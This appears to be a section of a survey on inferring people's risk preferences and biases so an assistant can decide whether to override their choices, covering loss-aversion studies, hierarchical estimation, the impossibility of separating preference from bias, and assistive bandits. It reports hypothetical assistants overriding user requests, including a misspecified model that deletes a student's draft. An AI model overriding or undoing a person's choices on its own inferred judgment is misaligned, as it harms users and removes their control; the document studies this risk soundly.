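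Some people may also follow a different decision rule. A finite mixture model assumes that a population consists of a few types, and it jointly estimates each type's parameters and share of the population. *Risk and Rationality* (Bruhin, Fehr-Duda and Epper, 2010) fitted such a model to two Swiss datasets and one Chinese dataset. In all three, about 80% of people distorted probabilities as prospect theory describes, and about 20% came close to always choosing the option with the highest average payoff. The model assigned nearly every individual to one type with near certainty.

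In a choice between a sure $35 and an even chance of $80, taking the $35 is a mistake for the 20% of people who maximise the average payoff, and it costs them $5 on average. But one choice does little to identify them, because with choice noise of $5 they still take the $35 about 27% of the time, compared with about 73% for someone with the median prospect-theory parameters. An assistant that starts from the 80:20 split and sees its user take the $35 once should lower its estimate of the chance that the user maximises the average payoff from 20% to 8%.

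### Is the average person averse to losses?

The usual figure for loss aversion (λ) is about 2. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, collected 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average of 1.96, with a 95% interval from 1.82 to 2.10. L'Haridon and Vieider's worldwide estimate was 1.94. In their model of how individuals vary, the median is 2, and 94% of people fall between 1 and 5. They assume that the logarithm of λ follows a bell curve, so only about one person in twenty would be loss tolerant, meaning that their λ is below 1 and they care more about gains than losses.

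*Looming Large or Seeming Small?* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2022) reports three surveys of representative samples of Americans, 3,000 people in all, with real money at stake. Around half of the participants were loss tolerant, and many accepted gambles that lose money on average. Experts had predicted that 70% to 90% of people would be loss averse.

Part of the gap exists because an average can be far from any individual's value. If half of a population had a λ of 0.8 and the other half 3.1, the average would be 1.95, but nobody would be near it. This cannot be the whole explanation, because l'Haridon and Vieider's median is also 2.

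A better explanation is that the participants differed between the two literatures. Most of the earlier estimates come from students and laboratory volunteers, and Chapman and colleagues found that loss aversion is more common among people with higher cognitive ability. If so, studies of students would overstate loss aversion. However, l'Haridon and Vieider found slightly lower loss aversion among students with better grades. Both results could be right, because grades are a rough measure of ability and students cover only part of its range, but the link between ability and loss aversion is not settled.

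Estimates of loss aversion may also depend on the method. L'Haridon and Vieider's measure, λ, depends on a single gamble with both a gain and a loss. If an experimenter fixes the gain at $20 and asks for the largest loss a person would risk, on a list from $0 to $20, someone who ticks a line at random will choose $10 on average, which implies a λ of 2. If the experimenter instead asks people to accept or reject a set of gambles, half with a positive expected value and half with a negative one, the same random answering would suggest no loss aversion.

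Santos-Pinto, Bruhin and colleagues (2015), in *Detecting Heterogeneous Risk Attitudes with Mixed Gambles*, used yes-or-no questions of this kind and found that half of their subjects behaved as expected-utility maximisers, who give losses no special weight. Models with a reference point described the other half better. Together, these studies suggest that a λ of 2 summarises the experimental literature well but is a poor guess about an adult the assistant has just met.

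### One person, several measurements

Differences between people are useful to an assistant only if they are stable. In *The risk elicitation puzzle* (2017), Pedroni, Frey and colleagues gave 1,507 adults six standard tests of risk preference. A person who looked cautious in one test could easily look bold in another, even when the researchers compared people's rank order or the fitted parameters of cognitive models instead of raw scores. One reason was that people used different strategies in different tests.

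*Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) compared 39 measures of risk preference in the same group of people. Their choices in paid tasks correlated only weakly with their self-reported risk taking. The self-reports, however, correlated with each other well enough to reveal a general factor, which also predicted real activities such as smoking. This factor had hardly changed when 109 of the participants came back six months later. People therefore seem to have a lasting attitude to risk, but a single gambling task measures it badly.

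Noise accounts for some of the disagreement between tasks. Two measurements can correlate only as far as each is repeatable:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(repeatability of the first × repeatability of the second)

Two measures of exactly the same trait correlate at only 0.55 if each has a repeatability of 0.55, as the students' valuations did in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. But noise cannot explain all of the disagreement between measures. Anlló and colleagues fitted people's learned choices and their lottery choices with the same kind of parameter, which shrinks the value of the 10-point prize. The two parameters correlated at only 0.08 across people. Even if each had a repeatability as low as 0.5, the true correlation would be about 0.16. Watching someone play a bandit therefore lets you predict almost nothing about how they will choose between lotteries with stated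 odds.

Parameters fitted to a person's bandit play may not predict their later play. Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Test-retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters*, had 69 people play a two-armed bandit twice, five weeks apart. On a scale where 0 means no agreement between sessions and 1 means perfect agreement, the fitted parameters scored between 0.02 and 0.52, while personality and cognitive tests scored between 0.67 and 0.93. Simulated players with stable parameters gave much better agreement, so the method probably didn't cause the low scores. People's stress and happiness on the day explained some of the change.

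Mkrtchian, Valton and Roiser (2023), in *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters*, reported more encouraging results. Their 50 participants played a four-armed bandit with drifting payoffs and a gambling task, then repeated both two weeks later. Reliability was fair to good for the bandit parameters and good to excellent for the risk and loss aversion parameters. Participants' own parameters also predicted their later choices better than other people's parameters did. The shorter gap between sessions and the different bandit may each explain part of the difference from the five-week study.

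Circumstances also affect choices. Fehr-Duda, Bruhin and colleagues (2010) show in *Rationality on the rise* that relative risk aversion increases with the stakes, whereas the usual one-parameter utility formula treats it as constant. An assistant that fitted that formula to $10 bets would probably underestimate its user's caution about $10,000. In the survey from the first months of the pandemic, Rachev and colleagues found more safe choices than in data from calmer times, and a larger framing effect, which was larger still among people who reported more stress. The earlier data came from different people, so the comparison shows only that the average changed.

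### What an average parameter does to an unusual person

Suppose someone accepts a bet with an even chance of winning $60 or losing $40. Leaving out curvature and probability weighting, its value to them is

0.5 × 60 − λ × 0.5 × 40 = 30 − 20λ

A person with a λ of 1 values the bet at $10. With a λ of 2, the bet's value is −10, which is as bad as a sure loss of $5 because that loss also counts double. With a λ of 3, the bet is as bad as a sure loss of $10.

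An assistant that assumes a λ of 2 for everybody treats each acceptance of the bet as a mistake that costs $5. Blocking the bet saves the typical person $5, but it takes $10 from a person with a λ of 1 every time. With a noise of $5, the assistant predicts that a person with a λ of 2 will accept such a bet 27% of the time, so it can explain any one acceptance as a slip. Four acceptances in a row would have a probability of only about 0.5%, but an assistant with a fixed λ does not revise it in response.

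The harm does not cancel out across users either. Imagine a population in which a quarter of people have a λ of 1, half have a λ of 2 and a quarter have a λ of 3, so that the average is exactly 2. They accept the bet 88%, 27% and 12% of the time. For each person offered the bet, blocking all acceptances gains

0.5 × 0.27 × $5 + 0.25 × 0.12 × $10 ≈ $0.97

and loses

0.25 × 0.88 × $10 = $2.20

Even with the correct average, the assistant leaves its users worse off by about $1.23 per offer, because the people who accept a bet are mostly those it suits.

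### Combining the population with the person's own choices

A hierarchical estimate avoids this by treating each person's parameter as a draw from a population. The population supplies the starting belief, and the person's own choices then revise it. In the example, the assistant starts with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25% for a λ of 1, 2 and 3. It multiplies each by the probability that such a person accepts the bet and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%:

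| λ | Before any choice | After one acceptance | After three acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 57% | 94% |
| 2 | 50% | 35% | 5% |
| 3 | 25% | 8% | under 1% |

Before the person has chosen, advising against the bet is right on average. After one acceptance, blocking the bet would gain about $2.50 on average (0.35 × $5 + 0.08 × $10) and lose about $5.70 (0.57 × $10), so the assistant should defer. After three acceptances, the assistant can be fairly sure that the bet suits this person.

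For a parameter that can take any value, the usual estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = population average + weight × (person's own average − population average)
weight = variance between people / (variance between people + noise variance / number of measurements)

If a measurement has a repeatability of 0.55, a single measurement of a person gets a weight of 55%, and the population average gets the rest. The average of four measurements gets 83%, and the average of ten gets 92%. With a repeatability of 0.2, within the range Schaaf and colleagues found for bandit parameters, the weights are 20%, 50% and 71%. An assistant that knows little about how someone learns should therefore stay close to the population average for longer.

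When an assistant has few measurements of a person, its advice can depend on which population it starts from. The $60 bet is worth taking for anyone with a λ below 1.5. Suppose one measurement puts a person's λ at 1.2 and gets 55% of the weight, with the rest on the population median. Averaging the logarithm of λ is best because λ is a ratio. If the median is 2, as among l'Haridon and Vieider's students, the estimate is 1.51, and the assistant advises against the bet. If the median is 1, which is closer to Chapman and colleagues' Americans, the estimate is 1.11, and the assistant recommends it. After four measurements that average 1.2, the two estimates are 1.31 and 1.16, so the assistant recommends the bet in both cases.

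An assistant's estimate of one person also depends on the shape it assumes for the population. L'Haridon and Vieider, who estimated a population distribution from 2,939 students, assumed that each parameter has a single peak and that a person's parameters are uncorrelated. If people instead fall into two types, as in *Risk and Rationality*, a single-peaked model pulls its estimate of someone who weighs probabilities correctly toward a middle value that fits neither type. More choices from the person weaken this pull, but only if the person has not changed in the meantime. To estimate a learning rate that shifts with mood or stress, the assistant needs recent choices, and it has fewer of those.

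## Telling a bias from a preference

Even a precise estimate of a person's parameters leaves open which of them describe tastes and which describe mistakes.

### Three readings of the $35

The table compares how an override would affect someone who took the sure $35 over a 50% chance of $80, under three explanations of that choice.

| Explanation | What the gamble is worth to the person | Effect of switching them to it |
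|---|---|---|
| Square-root utility, correct view of the odds | $20 | Loses $15 |
| Prospect theory's curved values, mistaken view of the odds | about $36.40 | Gains about $1.40 |
| Neutral to risk, chose by a slip | $40 | Gains $5 |

The middle row treats the median person's weight of 0.42 on an even chance as an error.

Suppose an assistant starts out thinking the three explanations are equally likely and assumes a choice noise of $5. After seeing the person take the $35 once, it should assign about 49% probability to square-root utility, 38% to misjudged odds and 14% to a slip. An override would then cost the person about $6 on average, so the assistant should not override the choice.

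Further choices narrow this down. If the person takes the $35 a second time, the probability of a slip falls to about 5%. The assistant can then offer a choice between a sure $7 and a 5% chance of $100. That chance is worth 25 cents to someone with square-root utility, $5 to someone neutral to risk and about $10 to someone with the median prospect-theory parameters, so only the last of these people should choose it over the $7.

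A few tests like this can show that someone chooses as prospect theory predicts, but not whether the weight of 0.42 is an error. One person may misjudge an even chance, while another may see the odds correctly and still want to give a win less weight, perhaps because they strongly dislike disappointment. If both have the same parameters, they make the same choices in every gamble, but an override helps only the person who misjudges the odds.

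### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this problem. They divide a person into preferences, R, which score every action in every situation, and a planner, p, which turns preferences into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and error. The resulting behaviour is π:

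p(R) = π

An observer wants to infer R from π. Armstrong and Mindermann make this as easy as possible by assuming the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Their argument has four steps.

1. Any preferences at all can fit the behaviour. For every R there is a planner that produces π, such as one that ignores R and always outputs π. The person who took the $35 might love money, hate it or not care about it.
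2. The observer cannot play safe. Whatever it does on the person's behalf, there are preferences that fit the behaviour and make its regret at least half as large as the worst possible.
3. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out p and R. Running p on R gives π, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than π itself. But some absurd pairs are hardly more complicated than π. In one, the person has no preferences and acts out π regardless. In another, they want to do exactly what they do in every situation, so they never make a mistake. In a third, they want to avoid exactly what they do, and always pick what they want least.
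4. Reversing both parts of the true pair gives another pair of almost the same length. A person who wants money and is good at getting it behaves exactly like one who wants to lose money and is systematically wrong about how. An assistant that settled on the reversed pair would work against its user.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify details such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The third and fourth steps do not depend on this conjecture, but they do assume a programming language without strange built-in shortcuts.

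More data cannot help an observer who already knows all of π. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about records of any length. If two possible worlds would produce identical records but require different actions, any method that relies only on the record will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. Reliable statements from the person, experiments, or well-founded limits on which worlds are possible can resolve the ambiguity.

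Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing information normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about what people probably want and what counts as roughly rational. These beliefs cannot be learned from observation alone. People often agree when they judge each other's preferences, so they must share some of these assumptions. Nearly everyone would assume that the person who took the $35 does not hate money, which rules out the absurd pairs. But that assumption is not enough to determine whether the person misjudged the odds or really dislikes disappointment, since both are ordinary human traits.

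### Building assumptions into the model

One approach is to include a specific bias in the model of the person and infer its strength together with the person's preferences. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, which makes people especially impatient about the near future. The model divides the value of a reward by 1 + k × delay. If k is 1 and the delay is in days, the person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 now, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days.

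In the main example from Evans and colleagues, Alice walks towards a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop and goes in. Another branch of the donut shop was closer to where she started, and she would have gone there if she had wanted donuts all along. The model therefore infers either that her choices are very noisy or that she wanted the café and did not foresee the temptation. In a second example, someone eats at the donut shop twice and at the café once, taking a long detour around the donut shop to reach the café. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers that this person prefers donuts. Their model, which includes hyperbolic discounting, gives a 59% probability that the person prefers the café.

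Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same walks. A group of 120 people who knew that Alice had chosen the café before rated temptation as the best explanation. Other groups, of 31 and 40 people, were not told this and more often mentioned simple preferences or false beliefs, such as Alice not knowing about the closer branch. In the example with three meals, 54% of 50 people thought the person preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. This suggests that people do not simply assume that others prefer what they choose most often, though the result is also compatible with an even split. The experiments compare the model with people's guesses, so they cannot show that either is right about Alice.

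An assistant can do harm if its model assumes the wrong human bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A model that attributes the delay to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and an assistant using that model might then delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

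Shah and colleagues instead tested whether a neural network could learn how a person plans. To get around the impossibility result, they assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and either that the person is close to optimal or that the assistant knows the goal in some of the tasks. They simulated 12 kinds of people finding their way around small grids with good and bad squares. Some were short-sighted, some were impatient, and some were over- or underconfident about their chance of slipping off course. Half of the 12 also made random errors. Each method inferred what these people wanted and planned a route for them. The table shows the average reward as a share of the maximum.

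| How the method treats the person | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Assumes they are optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumes noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Learns how they plan, knowing the goal in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks | 89.5% |
| Learns how they plan, knowing no goals, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learns how they plan, knowing no goals, with no such starting point | 2.6% |

The last row shows the impossibility result in practice. Without any assumption about the person's competence, the network predicted their moves well but learned almost nothing about what they wanted.

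Learning also reduced accuracy, because the network planned only approximately. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact calculation that assumed optimal planning, the method scored between 87% and 99% for the biased people who made no random errors, better than the learned planners. In these grids, knowing which square a person is heading for is usually enough, so many biases have little effect on the score. But the exact method scored only 9% for people who were unbiased but noisy. Shah and colleagues recommend combining learning from data with what psychologists already know about biases.

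### Mistakes that reveal preferences

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that an irrational person's preferences can often be easier to infer than a perfectly rational person's. The study used simulated people because a real person's true preferences are unknown, so inferences about them can't be checked. It covered eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism, noise and a prospect-theory bias, at various strengths. An observer who knew the type and strength of the bias watched up to 30 moves and tried to work out which of 64 possible sets of preferences the person had. For every type except the prospect-theory bias, there was some strength at which the observer learned more from the biased person than from a rational one.

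Different preferences can lead a rational person to the same action. In a driving simulation, four drivers with different preferences all merged in the same way when they planned seven steps ahead, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about those preferences. When they planned only three steps ahead, the drivers who cared most about speed left the road to overtake, while the others merged normally. Seeing a driver's behaviour then removed about half of the observer's uncertainty about their preferences.

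Noise in a person's choices helps for a similar reason. Someone who always takes the better option reveals only which one they like more. If an observer knows that a person's choice noise is $5 and sees them take the $35 about 27% of the time, the observer can infer that the gamble is worth about $5 more to them. The threshold rule for overriding needs this difference in value.

The exception is important for gambles. Chan and colleagues' prospect-theory bias compressed gains and losses and gave losses more weight, but it did not distort probabilities. The two most helpful biases, optimism and one that made every outcome look almost equally likely, did distort them. So their results give no reason to expect loss aversion to make preferences easier to infer, but misjudged odds might.

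Telling a bias from a preference requires the right model of how the person decides. When Chan and colleagues' observer treated a biased person as noisily rational, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. For example, a short-sighted person may take a small reward nearby because they never considered a larger one farther away. An observer that assumes noisy rationality would infer that the two rewards are worth about the same to them. Assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength was still often much better than assuming noisy rationality.

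Hong and Bhatia (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error of the worst possible kind in the model of a person can produce an arbitrarily large error in the inferred preferences. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, though, the error in the preferences grows only in proportion to the error in the model. More recent models include other causes of human error, such as limits on attention in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025).

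People who are still learning what they like pose a related problem. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider a film service whose user tries several genres before discovering a taste for thrillers. They first assume only that the user's average regret per round shrinks to zero. The service can then find the best option by predicting that the user's latest choice is their favourite, since this does almost as well as the user. But they prove that no method can be sure of learning how much the user likes each option, so the service may know what to recommend without knowing how bad an occasional departure would be. If the user instead settles into noisy rationality with a known amount of noise, the service can estimate how much they like each option from how often they choose it.

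### Changing what the person faces

Observers can learn more about a person's preferences by watching them in different situations. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of methods for inferring preferences, cites a 2022 proof that if an observer watches someone in several sufficiently different environments, what the observer learns carries over to a new one, even if it does not fully determine the person's preferences. Such results assume the observer already knows how the person plans, so they do not answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

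*Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) does allow for error. In its model, a deliberate system and a second system both influence every choice. Choices between pairs of options cannot reveal the deliberate ranking, but choices among pairs and triples can, because the ranking affects how the odds between two options change when a third is added. An assistant could in principle add a third option to the $35 choice to infer the person's deliberate ranking, but the inference would depend on the assumption that people have two such systems.

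In a bandit task, an observer can mistake a player's bias for a difference in the environment, as well as for a preference. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a player who misreads some payoffs. Suppose two machines pay 70% and 30% of the time, and the player misreads one result in five, so the machines seem to pay 62% and 38% of the time. This player's choices follow exactly the same pattern as those of an accurate player whose machines really do pay 62% and 38%. An observer who sees only the choices can never tell the two players apart, and in simulations every classifier was right half the time. An observer who also saw the payoffs could distinguish them.

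Biechy and colleagues then consider confirmation bias, in which a player discounts bad results from a machine they already think well of. An observer can detect this bias by making the machine pay nothing for a while. A biased player keeps choosing the machine after an accurate player would have lost confidence in it. In simulations, the test took 16 rounds if the observer could make the player stay at the machine and 27 if not, with an error rate of about 5%. They consider even 16 failures in a row too disruptive for real users. They want designers to prohibit fabricated outcomes and to test people only with their consent, at low stakes and with evidence the person can check.

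### Easy cases, explanations and second thoughts

Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker hand to illustrate two more sources of evidence. Alice has strong cards and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win, having worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, having judged from his confident manner that he must have a better hand. Knowing how she reached her decision would show which she wants. So would watching her in an easier case, where she already knows Bob's cards, if we assume that people make fewer mistakes in easy cases.

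For the $35, an easy case is one without risk, since a person who prefers a sure $35 to a sure $40 has almost certainly misread something. Oprea's riskless versions of gambles apply the same idea to the arithmetic. As the dispute over them shows, such tests work only if the person understands the rules, and explaining the rules can influence the answer. *Clearing up confusion without biasing the subject* tested whether a chatbot could explain Oprea's tasks without giving advice, using simulated participants who tried to get advice from it. With a mid-sized model, fewer than 1% of replies contained advice, but nearly one in ten 15-exchange conversations did. Requests for worked examples were the hardest to handle without giving advice.

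Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, also asked people to reconsider their own choices. They first offered participants a set of rules, such as the independence assumption that the Allais choices violate. Anyone who accepted a rule let it make some paid choices for them. About 85% accepted the standard rules and only about 10% accepted reversed versions, so people were not just agreeing with everything. Participants then chose between gambles, and those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who had not. When shown the conflict, they changed the gamble in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13%, and left the conflict unresolved in just over a third.

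Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, ran a similar test with 596 students and hypothetical retirement investments. They showed students pairs of their own choices, some consistent and some not, and let them change either, both or neither. Students who came for two sessions revised 46% of the inconsistent choices but only 1.9% of the consistent ones, so they were not changing answers just because they had the chance. Over the two sessions, inconsistencies fell from 22.4% of the possible cases to 8.4%.

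Two of the results are relevant to the choice of the $35. The students became more consistent when they reconsidered their choices, but not systematically more or less cautious, so much of their caution remained after they reflected. They also did not become more consistent with the rule that a choice should not depend on what might have happened otherwise. Breaking that rule is a sign of regret, and someone who takes the $35 because they would hate to end up with nothing after turning down a sure sum may well stand by that reason.

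Second thoughts are not always a reliable standard. Benjamin and colleagues note that people also change their minds when a temptation is near, and they trust the method most for abstract choices made calmly. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) raises the possibility that people who stand by choices that violate the axioms of expected utility consider those choices rational, in which case expected utility may be the wrong standard for them.

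An assistant can also learn from how a person responds to advice. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, by De Peuter and Kaski, describes an assistant that suggests an action, which the person accepts or rejects, and then updates its beliefs about both their goals and their biases. The person is more likely to switch the better the suggestion looks to them. With the same $5 noise, the chance of accepting a suggestion to take the gamble would be about 73% for a risk-neutral person who had slipped, 27% for someone who misjudges the odds and 5% for someone with square-root utility. Acceptance would therefore almost rule out square-root utility, and the person would have made the decision to switch themselves. In simulations of planning a day trip and managing stock, people with such an adviser did better than people whose assistant learned their goals and then acted for them.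 An assistant that could both advise and act did better still, but with weaker safety guarantees.

### Evidence that the $35 was a mistake

If the person says at once that they pressed the wrong button, the assistant needs no further evidence. Otherwise it should first check that the person can state the payoffs and odds correctly. It also needs a second choice to compare with the first, because taking $35 over an even chance of $80 does not by itself show a bias.

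Dividing both probabilities by five gives a suitable choice, between a 20% chance of $35 and a 10% chance of $80. Someone with square-root utility prefers the chance of $35, just as they preferred the sure sum. Someone with the median prospect-theory parameters switches to the chance of $80. If the person switches like this on several pairs of choices, the assistant can show them the conflict without suggesting which answer to change. It can also mix in some pairs they answered consistently, as Benjamin and colleagues did.

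If the person then changes the first choice to the gamble and chooses it again later without a prompt, there is good reason to call the original choice a mistake. If they change the second choice to the chance of $35, their caution looks like a preference. If they understand the conflict and keep both answers, the assistant has no basis for calling either one an error, and regret may explain the choices.

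If the time each question takes is worth $1 to the person, two questions cost more than the $1.40 gained by correcting misjudged odds, so testing is worthwhile only when the stakes are higher or the same kind of choice keeps coming up. The strongest evidence comes from people who have just corrected themselves, and they do not need an override. An override would matter only for later choices that they make in a hurry or without the assistant's help, and even then a proven bias does not by itself give the assistant permission to act.

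## Helping a person who is choosing in a bandit task

In a bandit task, the person learns about an arm only when somebody pulls it, so an assistant that overrides their choice affects what they learn as well as the immediate payoff. The assistant can steer them back to a good arm that they gave up on too early, or it can keep them from discovering how good that arm is.

### The rules of the game

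*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* describes the problem as a game between a person and an assistant. Every round has three steps:

1. The person names the arm they want, going by the payoffs they have seen so far.
2. The assistant pulls that arm or a different one.
3. The person sees which arm the assistant pulled and what it paid.

The assistant never sees a payoff, only the person's requests and its own pulls. The paper gives the example of a robot that helps someone organise a desk. The owner doesn't know which layout suits them until they have tried it, and the robot can't tell directly whether they like it.

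The pair can always do as well as the person alone, because the assistant can pull whichever arm the person names. But the pair can't beat the best strategy available to a player who sees every payoff, so the assistant can help only people who play worse than that strategy.

### When learning looks like noise

A person who already knows which arm is best, and sometimes names another by mistake, is easy to help. The assistant keeps a tally of requests and pulls the arm with the most. However long the game lasts, the expected regret stays below a fixed limit:

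limit = sum over worse arms of (best arm's average payoff − this arm's average payoff) / (√(best arm's share of requests) − √(this arm's share of requests))²

If the better of two machines pays $5 more on average and the person names it 73% of the time, the limit on the loss with the assistant is about $44. Without the assistant, the person would lose that much in 33 rounds, and the loss would keep growing.

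The same tally can do harm if the person is still learning. Suppose they know that a safe machine always pays 50 cents, but don't know that a second machine pays $1 on 80% of pulls and nothing on the rest. They ask for whichever machine has the higher average so far, except on one round in ten, when they try the other. They start with the second machine, and it pays nothing. They then ask for the safe machine for several rounds, so it leads the tally. When they ask for the second machine again, the assistant treats the request as a slip and pulls the safe one, so they learn nothing new. On their own, they would have kept retrying the second machine, and its wins would soon have brought them back to it. With this assistant, they will probably stay at the safe machine and earn an average of 30 cents less per round.

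The paper's theorem covers a simpler learner, who also chooses between a known machine and an unknown one but always names the one that looks best and never experiments. If this learner and the assistant both choose the known machine in the same round, they stay on it for the rest of the game. This happens with a fixed probability when the unknown machine is better, so the average regret per round does not shrink to zero. Noisy rationality treats each mistake as independent, but a learner's mistakes can reinforce themselves, as in the hot stove effect. Years later, in *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, lead researcher Lawrence Chan called this theorem the paper's main result.

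### Making sure the person sees every arm

The assistant can avoid the trap if the person names the arm with the highest average reward so far more often than any other arm, which is a weak condition. The assistant sets aside some rounds to pull each arm regardless of what the person asks for, and it makes these rounds rarer as the game goes on. In all other rounds, it pulls the arm the person has named most often.

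In the example, the assistant could force a pull of the second machine on rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It would force ten pulls in the first 1,000 rounds and 20 in the first million, so the average reward lost to them per round shrinks to almost nothing. After ten pulls, the second machine has less than a 1% chance of still looking worse than the safe one. The person then asks for it on most rounds, and eventually it leads the tally.

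This guarantee applies only in the long run. The tally counts every request since the start, so if the person changes their mind after 500 rounds, the new favourite needs about 500 more rounds to take the lead. An assistant with only 50 rounds has to make better use of each request, which requires knowing more about how the person chooses.

### A poor player who is easy to help

In win-stay, lose-shift, a classic bandit strategy, the player stays with a machine after a win and moves to another after a loss. They remember only the last payoff, so they never settle on the best machine. If one machine wins $1 on 75% of pulls and another on 25%, this player spends only about three quarters of their time at the better one. However long they play, they earn about 12.5 cents a round less than if they always chose the better machine.

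But for an assistant that knows the strategy, each request reveals the last payoff, because the person names the arm the assistant just pulled if it won and a different arm if it lost. The table shows a game of four rounds with two machines that pay $1 or nothing. The assistant starts by treating every win probability as equally likely, so its estimate for a machine is (wins + 1) / (pulls + 2).

| Round | Person names | What the assistant learns | Estimates (left, right) | Assistant pulls | Payoff, seen only by the person |
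|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | Nothing yet | 50%, 50% | Left | $1 |
| 2 | Left | Round 1 won | 67%, 50% | Left | $1 |
| 3 | Left | Round 2 won | 75%, 50% | Left | Nothing |
| 4 | Right | Round 3 lost | 60%, 50% | Left | $1 or nothing |

In round 4 the person asks for the right machine because of a single loss. The assistant has inferred two wins and one loss on the left, and this is the last round, so there is no point in exploring. Overriding the request earns the person 10 cents more on average. If there were a fifth round and the person asked for the left machine, that would mean the fourth pull had won, even though they had asked for the right machine in round 4.

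The assistant therefore has all the information that a player who saw the payoffs would have, so it can follow any strategy that player could, including the best one. The paper proves that such a team can match optimal play when every payoff is a win or a loss. If payoffs came in many sizes, staying or shifting would reveal much less about them. The proof also assumes that the person keeps following the rule while the assistant overrides them, but a real person might change how they ask after noticing the overrides.

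What matters is how much the requests reveal. A player who named one fixed arm after every win and another after every loss would do badly alone, but would be just as easy to help. The paper also derives a minimum. Information is measured in bits, and one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. To pull a wrong arm no more than a share f of the time, the assistant needs requests that carry at least this much information about which arm is best:

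(1 − f) × log₂(number of arms) − 1

With 16 arms and an error rate of 10%, that is 2.6 bits. Chan's later review calls the win-stay, lose-shift result "pretty obvious", since telling your partner what you want helps in a cooperative game.

A request can also be informative without being useful, and the two aims may conflict. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies this conflict in a repeated game where the person knows their own preferences, which may change every round. The assistant sees the person's action and the resulting reward but not the preferences. The paper gives the first efficient learning methods with a proven guarantee for such games. In the long run, the pair earns at least about 63% of what the best fixed joint plan would have earned. The paper also proves that no fast method can guarantee a larger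 share unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. In its method, the person changes strategy rarely and the assistant adapts quickly, so the person's actions keep the same meaning long enough for the assistant to learn it.

### Fifty rounds with simulated people

The 2019 paper tested its theory on simulated games with four arms and 50 rounds. Each arm won or lost, and its win probability was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The best of four such arms wins 80% of the time on average, so a player who knew it from the start would win about 40 rounds. The simulated people used one of five learning strategies:

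- Greedy with exploration: name the arm with the best record, but pick at random on one round in ten.
- Win-stay, lose-shift.
- Thompson sampling: draw a plausible win probability for each arm, given its record, and name the arm with the highest draw.
- Upper credible limit: add a bonus for uncertainty to each estimate and choose with some noise. Researchers have used this one to model human players.
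- Gittins index: a near-optimal calculation that values each arm for its likely payoffs and for what the player could learn from it.

The researchers trained a neural network as the assistant for each strategy. The network received only the arms requested and pulled, but during training it was rewarded according to the simulated payoffs. People who played win-stay, lose-shift had an average regret of about 7.3 alone and 3.5 with the assistant trained for that strategy. The best strategy without assistance had a regret of 3.2, and the researchers attributed the remaining gap to imperfect training.

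They also measured how much the first five requests revealed about the best arm for 12 strategies, including more and less random versions of the greedy and Thompson players. Regret with assistance was lower when the requests revealed more (correlation −0.82). Less random players were generally easier to help.

Next they paired each assistant with people it had not been trained for. The table shows how many wins per game the assistant added or lost, compared with the person playing alone. The last column is for an assistant that assumes the person already knows the best arm but sometimes picks another by mistake.

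| Person's real strategy | Assumes greedy | Assumes win-stay, lose-shift | Assumes Thompson | Assumes upper credible limit | Assumes Gittins | Assumes informed but noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy with exploration | +2.13 | −0.60 | −2.18 | −2.20 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +0.94 | +3.75 | +0.80 | +0.10 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.33 | +0.66 | +0.60 | +0.44 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
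| Upper credible limit | +1.76 | −1.19 | +2.51 | +2.43 | +0.74 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | −1.09 | −0.28 | −0.77 | −0.85 | −0.71 | −1.50 |

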